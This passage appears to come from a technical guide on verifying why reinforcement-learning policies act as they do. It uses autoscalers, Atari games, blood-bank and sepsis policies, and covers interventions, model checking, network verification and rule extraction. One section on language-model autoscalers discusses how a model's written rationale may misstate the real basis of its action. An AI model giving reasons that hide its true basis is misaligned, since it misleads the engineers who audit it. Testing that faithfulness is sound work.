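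Some of the claims are hard to test. One is that a policy noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that a network had not misunderstood something. A more testable claim is that a policy in a racing game reads the time of day from the background color and prepares for a new race. Someone could test this by changing the color in the middle of a race.

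Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a standard form:

*these objects* are salient, so the policy has learned *this representation*, resulting in *this behavior*.

For the autoscaler, the claim might be that utilization has a large attribution, so the policy has learned to recognize idle machines and will remove a machine whenever use is low, at any hour. The predicted behavior makes the claim testable, because an engineer can create a busy night or an idle midday and see whether the policy removes a machine.

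### Experiments in Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues tested three of their own claims on policies trained to play two Atari games. They used Toybox, a version of the games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object.

In Breakout, a player can open a tunnel through the wall of bricks to reach the top layers. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that policies learn to aim at it. If so, a tunnel in a different place should be about as salient. Researchers shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The saliency still didn't follow the tunnel and depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

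Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the policy used the score as a guide to where it was in the game. The researchers changed the display in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- setting it to a random number every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

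They ran 50 samples and followed each for 1,000 steps. Every intervention affected the total reward by a different amount, usually because the agent died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the four interventions, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

The saliency maps correctly showed that the policy depended on the displayed score, but they didn't show how it depended on the score or which changes to the score would harm its performance most.

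The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the policy has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers thought they had seen this pattern while watching the game, but neither test found it. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies, and was statistically significant for two of them, in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were all between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant.

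The Breakout and enemy experiments measured saliency, so they show that the maps were poor evidence for the claims, but not that the claims were false. A policy might avoid nearby enemies even if their saliency has nothing to do with distance. To test that, someone would have to move an enemy toward the player and record whether the player turns away. The score experiment tells us more about the policy because it measured what happened in the game. An engineer testing an autoscaler should likewise record the action, whether or not the attributions change.

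### Editing the input or changing the situation

A saliency method changes the image after the game has drawn it. Blurring a patch of the screen doesn't move the ball, and it can produce an image the game would never draw, for which the network's output may be arbitrary. With Toybox, the researchers changed the game's state and let the game draw the new image, so everything on the screen remained consistent.

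Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. The table adds an equivalent for an autoscaler, for a premise about low use.

| Kind | What changes | Example in a game | Example for an autoscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | only the input | adding noise to the image | overwriting the CPU reading with 90% |
| Semantics-preserving | the situation, but not the concept in question | reflecting the whole scene | moving an idle group from 10 p.m. to noon |
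| Fat-hand | the situation, including relevant things the tester meant to leave alone | teleporting the player | removing machines in order to raise utilization |

If low use is the premise, the policy should still remove machines when the idle group is moved to noon. To test the effect of higher utilization, the engineer can send more traffic to the same machines rather than take some away. Taking machines away would also shrink the group, so if the policy then stopped removing machines, the engineer couldn't tell whether it was responding to high use or to a small group.

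Overwriting a reading shows how the network's output depends on that input, and it requires one run of the policy and no simulator. But it may not show what the policy would do on a real busy night, when several readings change together.

### Telling a spurious premise from an impossible task

A policy that does badly in a changed situation may have relied on a spurious premise, or the change may have made the task impossible. For example, if a late sale brings more visitors than the maximum number of machines can serve, every policy will get a poor reward. The four-step method in *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) separates the two explanations by checking whether a policy with fewer features would have done better.

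1. Choose critical states. These are states whose estimated future reward is at least as high as that of every state the policy could reach in one step. They often come just before a large reward.
2. Train policies on subsets of the features. A single network learns all of them by playing each training episode with a random subset visible, an approach adapted from de Haan and colleagues' work on imitation.
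3. Break correlations. Starting from a critical state, set one feature to a new value, and keep the result only if the original policy has rarely or never been in that state. Novelty is 1/√n for a state visited n times, and 1 for a state never visited. The experiments required a novelty above 0.9, which allows at most one visit, since two visits give 0.71.
4. Run the original policy and the subset policies for a few steps in the new situation, and compare their rewards.

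If the original policy fails and a subset policy does much better, the method flags a spurious premise. If all the policies fail, the situation may be unsolvable. For the autoscaler, suppose the original policy removes a machine during a late sale and response times rise. If a policy trained without the clock keeps the machine and does well, the task was possible, and the original policy probably failed because it relied on the clock.

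Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that was highly correlated with the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so that the policy had to rely on the description. The method found 16 critical states and created an average of 8.81 changed situations for each. It flagged four states, one for each possible destination, in which the passenger was about to get out. It flagged none of the states where the taxi was about to pick up the passenger, since the destination doesn't matter yet.

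In a traffic simulation, a policy was trained to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic light. The method found two critical states and flagged the one at the light. When the light was red and the car in front drove on, the policy followed it, whereas a policy trained without the other car's action stopped. The other car's action was a spurious feature only at the red light. The policy needs it elsewhere to avoid a collision, so a premise has to state the situations in which it applies.

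After the researchers retrained both policies to use the suggested features in the flagged situations, the method flagged nothing. For the traffic policy, they also changed the training so that the car in front sometimes ran the light, and that change alone might have fixed the problem.

These results show that the method can find a spurious premise that the researchers planted. The researchers also knew which subsets to try, and used only 4 of the 32 possible subsets for the taxi and 3 of the 64 for the traffic simulation. They worked out by hand which parts of the state space each problem affected.

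The number of runs grows quickly with the number of features. With N features and M values for each, there are up to N × M changed situations per critical state and up to 2ᴺ subsets of features. An autoscaler with 13 features and 10 values for each would have 130 situations per state and 8,192 subsets. Trying every situation with every subset from 100 critical states would take about 106 million short runs, although the novelty filter would remove some.

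The rule for choosing critical states may also work badly for an autoscaler. The taxi gets a large reward for dropping off a passenger, so the state just before has a high value. An autoscaler's reward is its bill counted as a negative number, so a group with an idle machine usually has a lower value than the same group after the machine is removed. The rule would then skip the removals that the engineer wants to check. She can avoid this, and most of the effort, by starting from a specific premise and choosing the states herself.

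### A test for the autoscaler

Take the premise that, when at least four machines are running, the policy removes one because use is low, whatever the hour. An engineer with a simulator could test it as follows:

1. Run the policy on simulated traffic and save the full state of the simulator at moments when the policy removed a machine at low use.
2. Replay each moment unchanged to confirm that the policy removes the machine again.
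3. Restart the simulator 15 minutes before each moment, with enough extra traffic to bring utilization to about 80%. Block the controller's actions during those minutes so that the number of machines stays the same. At the original time, record whether the policy still chooses removal.
4. Restore the original traffic, set the clock to noon and then to other hours, and record the choice each time.

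The change covers 15 minutes because some policies use recent history, like the convolutional ones in the cloud study, which observed the last 15 time steps. Changing only the latest reading would show such a policy a sudden jump from idle to busy. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions work poorly on recurrent policies, so each run should start from a fresh copy of the saved state, including the policy's memory. If the policy samples its actions, the engineer should compare the probability of removal between runs, because single samples could differ by chance.

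As in Yang and colleagues' test of tool use, the result is a difference between two rates, here the removal rates with and without the change. The two changes give four possible patterns:

| More traffic, same hour | Same traffic, different hour | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| removal stops | removal continues | consistent with the intended premise |
| removal continues | removal stops | the policy relies on the clock |
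| removal stops | removal stops | the policy needs both low use and the right hour |
| removal continues | removal continues | either condition is enough, or neither matters |

A policy that removes machines only when use is low and it is night is safe during a late sale but wastes money on idle machines at midday. If the policy still removes machines after either change alone, the engineer has to make both changes at once. If it then keeps the machines on a busy midday, low use and night were each sufficient for removal, as in the earlier example of two sufficient causes. If it still removes them, it is acting on something else, such as the number of machines.

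Results may also be mixed. Suppose removal stops in 288 of 300 busy states, and the 12 exceptions all fall between 2 and 3 a.m. An average of 96% would hide that the policy ignores use for an hour every night. The engineer should check whether the exceptions have something in common before treating them as noise.

She should also try several levels of traffic, including none. Policy D, from the discussion of signs, removes a machine only when utilization is between 5% and 35%. Raising utilization from 10% to 80% stops the removal, as expected under the intended premise. She has to lower it to zero to see that the policy also keeps every machine when all of them are idle.

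Raising the traffic gradually also shows the level at which the removal stops. This is a form of counterfactual explanation, which describes how an input would have to change for the model to give a different output. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) warn that such explanations can mislead if the changes are unrealistic. They also argue that methods designed for classifiers can't be applied directly to policies, whose actions form a sequence and may serve a longer-term goal.

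### Why the queue has to change too

More traffic raises utilization, but it also lengthens the queue. In the simplest standard model, with one machine and requests that arrive at random, the average number of requests waiting is

ρ² ÷ (1 − ρ),

where ρ is utilization. At 20% utilization, an average of 0.05 requests are waiting. At 90%, the average is 8.1. If the engineer changed the CPU reading to 90% and left the queue empty, she would be describing a state that rarely lasts in practice.

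The result would also be hard to interpret. A sensible policy might keep removing machines because the empty queue shows that visitors aren't waiting, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't respond to how busy the machines are. Or the policy might stop removing machines only because the combination of readings is unfamiliar. Having the simulator compute the queue, response times and memory use avoids both problems.

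However, she can't tell which of these readings stopped the removal. That doesn't matter if the premise is about how busy the machines are. If it is specifically about CPU utilization, she needs situations in which the readings naturally diverge. A low-priority backup could raise CPU utilization without delaying visitors. A slow database could fill the queue while the CPUs sit idle, much like the network failure at Slack. If removal stops during the backup but continues with the slow database, the policy relies on CPU utilization and would probably repeat Slack's mistake.

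### What a sample can prove

If the policy removes a machine on even one busy night, the premise that it never does so is false. No number of successes can fully confirm the premise, but they can put an upper bound on how often it fails. If the policy failed in 1% of busy states, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An engineer who sees no failures in 300 can therefore put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The bound would be about 10% with no failures in 30 states, and about 1.6% with one failure in 300.

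The states have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive minutes from one evening are so similar that they may amount to little more than one test, so it is better to take one state from each of 300 simulated days. The limit also applies only to states like those in the sample, so if none of them fell on a holiday, it doesn't cover holidays. And 1% may still be too high, because it would allow an average of three bad removals in a five-hour sale with a decision every minute.

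The simulator is another source of error. In *SAIR*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of two earlier learned autoscalers in a simple queueing simulator, where each roughly halved the rate of late responses compared with an untrained network. On a live system, one never changed its initial allocation, and the other made only occasional changes during bursts. An engineer should therefore repeat at least a few tests on real machines, for example by sending artificial traffic to a test copy of the service.

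### Controllers that write out their reasons

Some recent autoscalers are language models, which can state a reason in words. *DIMWIT* (2026) calls such models directly to make scaling decisions and compares them with tuned Kubernetes thresholds and a learned autoscaler. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda, lists the explainability and auditability of autonomous cloud management among the problems needing urgent research.

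SAIR manages machine-learning services that process each request in several stages. Every 30 seconds, a language model receives the current readings, a set of past decisions with their rewards, and written guidelines. It returns an action, and a separate program limits the size of the change. In tests on four services, SAIR matched or beat the other deployed autoscalers on cost and on P99 latency, the response time that 99% of requests stay within. It improved P99 latency by up to 50%.

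One of its guidelines covers the situation that misled Slack's autoscaler. Under this guideline, late responses at low utilization mean that the system needs more capacity, and the wording includes "Trust the latency". The guideline's presence in the prompt doesn't show that the model follows it. In a related test, Su and colleagues removed past decisions from the prompt, and P99 latency rose by 16.8% on one service, so the model does use those decisions. An engineer could test the guideline the same way, by creating late responses at low utilization and comparing the model's actions with and without it.

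The researchers also slowed down chosen stages in 200 scenarios and checked whether the model could identify the bottleneck. It was right 86% of the time overall and about 70% of the time when several stages were slow. This is a good test of the diagnosis because the researchers changed the system itself and knew which stages they had slowed. The test doesn't show that each scaling action depended on the diagnosis.

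In the sample decisions in the SAIR paper, the model returns only an action. In *ORACL*, Bai, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write out its reasoning as well. The model summarizes the readings, lists possible faults, predicts what would happen if resources changed, and names the root cause. A program then extracts the action from the predictions. The researchers call the text "human-auditable rationales".

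The action comes from the text and so depends on it. But the model could write in its summary that utilization is low, then base its prediction that removing a machine will be harmless on the fact that it is night. Its training wouldn't necessarily discourage this. The reward depends on whether the root cause is correct, whether the format is valid and how long the text is, with a penalty for drifting too far from the previous version of the model. It doesn't depend on whether the stated observations led to the action, so a stated reason is also a hypothesis.

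*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tests whether written reasoning affects the decisions of a model for navigation and parking. The researchers first replaced the reasoning with a fixed text, and concluded that the reasoning drives the decision when the model writes the reasoning first. They then kept the reasoning plausible but reversed its conclusion. In one example, the original text cited a sign pointing left to an elevator as the reason to turn left, and the researchers kept the sign but changed the conclusion to a right turn. With such edits, the model's planned paths became worse, missing the correct endpoint by an average of 3.27 meters.

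This is good evidence that the text influences the decision, but weaker evidence that the stated reason does. In the edited example, the sign still points left, so a model that turns right follows the written conclusion even though it contradicts the stated reason. The researchers designed the edit to rule out that the model merely copies direction words, but the edited conclusion also contains a direction word.

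A more direct way to test a premise is to change the facts that the model cites. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether its behavior changes as the reasoning implies. If an autoscaler writes that it removed a machine because use was low, the engineer can raise the traffic at the same hour. If it then keeps the machine, the result supports the stated reason. If it removes the machine anyway and now writes that traffic will soon fall, the first explanation left out a reason that was enough by itself to remove the machine.

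She can also edit the reasoning and leave the situation alone, for example by replacing "utilization is low" with "utilization is high". *Project Ariadne* (2026) does this by changing one step and having the model regenerate all the later ones. If the later steps were kept, the old conclusion would remain in the text, and the model might just repeat it. Deciding in advance what the new action should be also helps. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions with a known target answer, and a change counts only if the model switches to that answer. For an autoscaler, switching from removing a small machine to removing a large one would not count, because high utilization is not a reason to remove machines.

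Bai and colleagues convert numerical readings into categories such as low, medium and high before giving them to the model. If "low" covers everything up to 40%, raising utilization from 20% to 35% leaves that part of the prompt unchanged, so the engineer's change has to be large enough to cross a boundary. SAIR also samples its model's output with some randomness, so she should run each situation several times and compare how often the model removes a machine.

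## Checking a premise across all the states a policy can reach

Suppose a policy acts on its intended premise in all but one of every 10,000 states. An engineer who tests 300 states at random will miss the exceptions 97% of the time, since 0.9999³⁰⁰ is about 0.97. An autoscaler that makes a decision every minute would reach such a state about once a week.

Some techniques cover far more states than sampling can. Model checking explores every state the policy can reach in a model of its environment. Network verification proves a property for all inputs in a region, and rule extraction condenses many decisions into a few readable rules.

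### Building the policy's Markov chain

A Markov decision process specifies the possible next states and their probabilities for each state and action. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only the probabilities remain, and the result is a Markov chain. The tool COOL-MC builds this chain for a trained policy. It starts from the initial state, runs the policy to get an action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. A model checker then calculates the probability of any event the engineer can write as a logical formula.

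In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, while ordering too few risks a shortage. The policy, trained with PPO, chooses an order each weekday and can't order at weekends. Its eight features include the day of the week and the amounts of stock with one, two, three, four and five days left.

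The full model has 1,684,220 states, but the policy can reach only about 5,200 of them. The probability of running out within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day) is 2.9%. For the best possible policy in this model, the probability is about 3 in 10 billion.

Simulation could also estimate the 2.9%, but it might never visit some of the rare states that the chain includes. The chain can also be used to calculate more detailed probabilities. For example, the probability of running out without stock first falling to between one and four units is 1.5%, so in about half of all shortages the staff would have no warning from low stock.

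### Labeling each state with its most important feature

These probabilities describe what the policy does. To study its reasons, Gross uses permutation importance to label each state with its most important feature. For each feature, the program replaces the value with values from other states, keeps the other features fixed, and records how often the policy's action changes. The feature whose replacement changes the action most often becomes the state's label.

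Friday is the last chance to order before the weekend, so the policy should probably take the day into account. Gross proposes this query to check:

P=? [ ◇ (friday ∧ ¬imp_d) ]

◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and imp_d marks the states where the day of the week is the most important feature. The query computes the probability of ever reaching a Friday on which another feature matters more. Gross presents it as a way to detect a policy that ignores the day before a weekend, but reports no value for it.

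A high value wouldn't prove that the policy ignores the day, because the day could be the second most important of the eight features and still change the order. The stock can also reveal the day. After the first week, no platelets on a Friday are in their last day of shelf life, because they could only have come from a Sunday order. A policy could recognize Fridays from such gaps and hardly need the day as a feature.

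Gross also used feature pruning, which sets the network's weights on one feature to zero, and then rebuilt the chain. Pruning the amount of stock with five days left raised the probability of running out from 2.9% to about 33%. Pruning the amount with four days left raised it to about 28%, and pruning the day of the week lowered it slightly. Gross concludes that the policy relies mainly on the age of the stock.

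Pruning a feature has the same effect as always setting it to zero, so it resembles an attribution with a zero baseline. For the day of the week, zero means Monday, so the test compares the policy with one that receives "Monday" every day. For the freshest stock, zero means that no delivery arrived. A sensible policy would then order more, which should make shortages rarer, but pruning the feature made them much more common. The paper doesn't address this. The result shows that the policy uses the feature, but not whether it does so sensibly.

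### A sepsis policy with a perfect score

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), the labels gave reason to doubt a policy with the best possible score. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, based on about 17,000 patient records, has 716 clinical states with 47 readings each. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It first learned to imitate an optimal policy and then trained on reward, while a separate program replaced any suboptimal action.

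Under this policy, patients survive with a probability of 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in the model (the lowest is 0.633). But in 93.4% of states, the most important feature was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suggests that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. It could then fail wherever the relationship between dose and condition differs from the one in the model.

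This suspicion is reasonable, but the labels don't confirm it. Each clinical state always has the same 47 readings, so the policy might use the fluid dose just to tell states apart. Shuffling the dose would then often change the action, even if the policy had never learned to continue the last dose. Both premises would be unsafe for real patients, but they would fail in different ways. Changing the patient's other readings while keeping the dose fixed would help to distinguish the two premises. The 93.4% also counts every state equally, however rarely patients reach it.

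### A query for an autoscaler

To use COOL-MC on an autoscaler, an engineer would need a model of the traffic and would have to round the readings to a limited number of levels. If the policy makes a decision every minute, the query that corresponds to the one about Fridays is

P=? [ ◇≤1440 (remove ∧ ¬imp_cpu) ]

This is the probability that, within a day, the policy removes a machine in a state where CPU utilization isn't the most important feature. The model checker's answer is exact for the model, but the label imp_cpu is a heuristic. It depends on which values the program happens to swap in, and some of the resulting combinations of values may be impossible.

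COOL-MC also accepts labels that the user defines, so the engineer can base one on an intervention instead. For each reachable state in which the policy removes a machine, she runs the policy again with utilization and the queue raised to a busy level. If it still removes a machine, she gives the state the label ignores_use. The query becomes

P=? [ ◇≤1440 ignores_use ]

The answer is 0 for the night-time policy that relies on utilization and 1 for the one that relies on the clock, because the clock-based policy removes a machine at ten every evening regardless of utilization.

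A simpler query would compute the probability that the policy ever removes a machine while use is high. But if the traffic model has no busy nights, the answer is 0 for both policies, and the engineer would not learn that one of them relies on the clock. If the model includes a late sale on one evening in 200, the answer for that policy is about 14% over 30 days. Even an exact answer to this query is therefore only as informative as the traffic model. The query with `ignores_use` avoids this problem because the engineer supplies the busy readings herself.

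COOL-MC requires a limited set of actions and a policy that depends only on the current state. Checking one of the convolutional policies in the cloud study would require including the last 15 time steps in each state, which could increase the number of states enormously.

### Proving a property of the network

A network verifier doesn't need a traffic model to check a single decision, because it searches all the inputs in a region for one that leads to a forbidden output. To prove that a policy never adds a machine when use is low and the queue is short, the engineer specifies:

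- inputs: utilization of at most 20%, at most five requests waiting, and every other feature anywhere in its range
- forbidden output: adding a machine has the highest score

The solver either finds an input that produces the forbidden output, which is a counterexample, or proves that there is none.

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Once the solver fixes which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a standard method can quickly determine whether any input meets both conditions. A network with 48 such units has up to 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. Solvers rule out most of them by bounding each unit's input, but the problem is NP-complete, so some networks may still take very long to check.

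Early work on learned controllers came from computer networking. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues introduced whiRL, a tool they used to check three controllers, including one that schedules computing jobs. whiRL followed each system for a fixed number of steps, so it could find violations but could rarely prove that a longer run would have none.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tool with k-induction. Suppose the property is that a controller eventually responds to idle machines. A violation would be an endless sequence of steps without a response. If the solver proves that no k steps in a row can pass without a response, whatever the starting state, the property always holds.

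They applied this to Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the Internet and has 30 inputs and 48 hidden units. With k = 2, they proved within seconds that Aurora eventually speeds up if network conditions stay excellent. Proving that it eventually slows down if conditions stay poor required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

Amir and colleagues also trained several new versions of Aurora to about the same reward and looked for situations in which each failed to slow down on a congested network. Aurora's inputs include the ratio of its sending rate to the rate at which the data arrives. Some versions failed only if the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. Whether others failed depended on how high the ratios were. Amir and colleagues conclude that policies with equal rewards can generalize very differently outside the training data.

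### What a proof shows about the reason

A policy that never adds machines would satisfy the property about low use and short queues without using either reading. Policies A and B, which score removal as v(1 − u) and v (with u for utilization and v for group size), show the same problem. For states with v of at least 0.7, a solver would give these results:

| Property | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
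| Always removes a machine when u is at most 0.2 | proved | proved |
| Never removes a machine when u is at least 0.5 | proved | counterexample, such as u = 0.9, v = 0.9 |

Both policies satisfy the property in the upper row, which covers idle machines, even though B ignores utilization. Proving both properties for A shows that raising utilization from 20% or less to 50% or more stops the removal, whatever the other features are. A's action therefore depends on utilization and does not also require a particular hour.

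The two proofs don't cover the range between 20% and 50%, where the action could switch back and forth. To check the direction there, the engineer can give the solver two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in utilization. The solver then searches for a violation, which is any case where the copy with the higher utilization has the higher removal score.

The solver may return a counterexample that can't occur, such as an average CPU utilization of 90% with a 90th percentile of zero. The engineer then has to add the missing constraint and run the solver again. She also has to choose the region of states to check. If she proves the property only for daytime, the policy may still ignore utilization at night.

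### Minimal sufficient explanations

A verifier can also explain a single decision by finding a minimal set of features that guarantees it, which is a sufficient reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. The usual method works through the features one at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature and have the solver check whether any value of the free features changes the action.
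3. If none does, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

This takes one solver query per feature. In the idle state with u = 0 and v = 0.9, a zero baseline gave policies A and B identical attributions. The method here returns both features for A and only group size for B, so it distinguishes the policies without a baseline.

The result can depend on the order in which the program frees the features. For the policy that removes a machine if utilization is low or if it is night, a program run on an idle night will keep utilization if it frees the clock first, and the clock if it frees utilization first. An engineer who runs the program once might find only the intended reason. The guarantee also applies only to the exact readings, so a result for 20% utilization doesn't cover 15%.

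Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extended the method to sequences of decisions, in which one action affects the next observation. Fixing a reading at one step may determine readings at later steps, so the explanation for the whole sequence can be shorter. They tested this on policies that cross a simulated grid, with eight readings per step:

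| Method | Average size of explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Explain each step separately | 34 readings | 1 second |
| Use the links between steps | 18 readings | 1 second |
| Find the smallest explanation | 7 readings | 39 seconds |

Fixing five readings was enough to force every move on one eight-step path. The researchers also compared their results with popular heuristic explanations, which were often unsound, meaning the features they selected didn't guarantee the actions.

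A later paper, *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026), covers systems that run indefinitely. In one example, a controller shares a resource between two users but never grants the second user access once the first has made a request. If both users make requests at every step, the first user's initial request is a sufficient reason for the second user never getting access. A reason can also be a pattern over time. For an autoscaler, it might be that utilization stayed below 40% for 15 minutes. The method works on a finite model of the whole system, and Frenkel and Rutman Moshe show that checking a reason is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

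### Extracting readable rules

Rule extraction can suggest premises for an engineer to verify. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) present a method called LEGIBLE in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. They run a policy for 600 episodes, record its decisions, and use a standard rule-learning program to find conditions that predict each action. The program favors features that influenced the policy's decisions according to LIME, which runs the policy on altered copies of a state and fits a simple model to the results. LEGIBLE keeps a rule only if it is at least 90% accurate and applies in at least 1% of cases.

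Some rules describe actions the policy avoids. *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, a poster on the method by Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, gives the example of a Pac-Man rule to avoid moving south when a ghost is close by in that direction.

LEGIBLE then uses the designers' knowledge to generalize the rules. For example, a Pac-Man policy that avoids walls to the north should avoid walls in every other direction too. The researchers force the policy to follow the generalized rules and measure its reward. If the reward rises, the policy hadn't learned to act the same way in equivalent situations.

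In six Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of the generalized rule sets significantly improved the reward, compared with at most 4% of random rule sets. In three of five driving simulations, however, random rules found more weaknesses than the generalized rules did. The researchers used a 5% significance level, so some of these improvements are probably due to chance. Combining the most useful rules helped more. In one driving simulation, doing so raised the average reward from 48.1 to 193.8, while training the policy for twice as long raised it only to 74.3.

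For an autoscaler, LEGIBLE might find the rule "don't remove a machine if use is high and it is day". If the designers specify that the time of day shouldn't matter, LEGIBLE would add the same rule for night. If blocking removals on busy nights then raises the reward, the policy must have been removing needed machines on those nights, and the engineer knows which situation to correct. But she would learn this only if the test workload included busy nights.

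SILVER derives rules from Shapley values. It computes these values for each visited state, uses them to group the states into one cluster per action, and finds points on the boundaries between clusters. It then converts these points back into states and fits a simple model to them, such as a decision tree. The original version inferred each boundary point's action from the nearby clusters, which works for two actions but becomes ambiguous with more. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the policy on each boundary state and records the action it takes.

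They tested this on Atari games. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so there were 36 pairs of clusters and 36 boundary points. The decision trees are short, but they contain conditions such as "feature 12 is at most 14,173.283". The features come from a network that compresses the image into 16 numbers, so you can't tell from the tree whether the policy is responding to a ghost or a pellet. An autoscaler's features already have names, which would make its tree much easier to read.

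### Faithful rules can hide a spurious premise

Researchers often judge extracted rules by their fidelity, which is how closely they reproduce the policy's decisions:

fidelity = visited states where the rules and the policy choose the same action ÷ all visited states.

Other studies compare scores. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021), the rules and the original policy each played 50 episodes and performed about equally well. Comparing scores is a weaker test of whether they act alike than comparing their actions directly, because different actions can earn the same reward.

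Neither measure shows that the rules give the policy's reasons. In the earlier example of the service where low use and night always coincide, the rule "remove a machine if use is below 40%" has 100% fidelity to the policy that relies on the clock, and it earns the same reward. An engineer who read the rule would wrongly conclude that the policy acts on the intended premise.

Rare exceptions in the data may not correct this. If a late sale occurs on one evening in 200, a rule describing what the policy does during the sale will apply in far fewer than 1% of states, so LEGIBLE would discard it. LEGIBLE has some protection because LIME changes the readings and measures how the policy responds. If the policy responds to changes in the hour but not in utilization, the rule-learning program will tend to favor the hour. SILVER has less protection because it uses conditional Shapley values, which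 give low utilization and night equal credit if they always coincide.

An engineer can also measure fidelity on constructed states, such as busy nights and idle middays, or she can give the rule to a verifier. The rule already has the form a verifier needs, with conditions on the inputs and a required action. Suppose the extracted rule is "remove a machine if use is below 40%", but the network has learned to follow the clock. The verifier would return an idle midday as a counterexample, because the policy keeps its machines then. If she also checks that the policy never removes a machine when use is above 60%, the verifier would return a busy evening at ten, because the policy removes machines at that hour.
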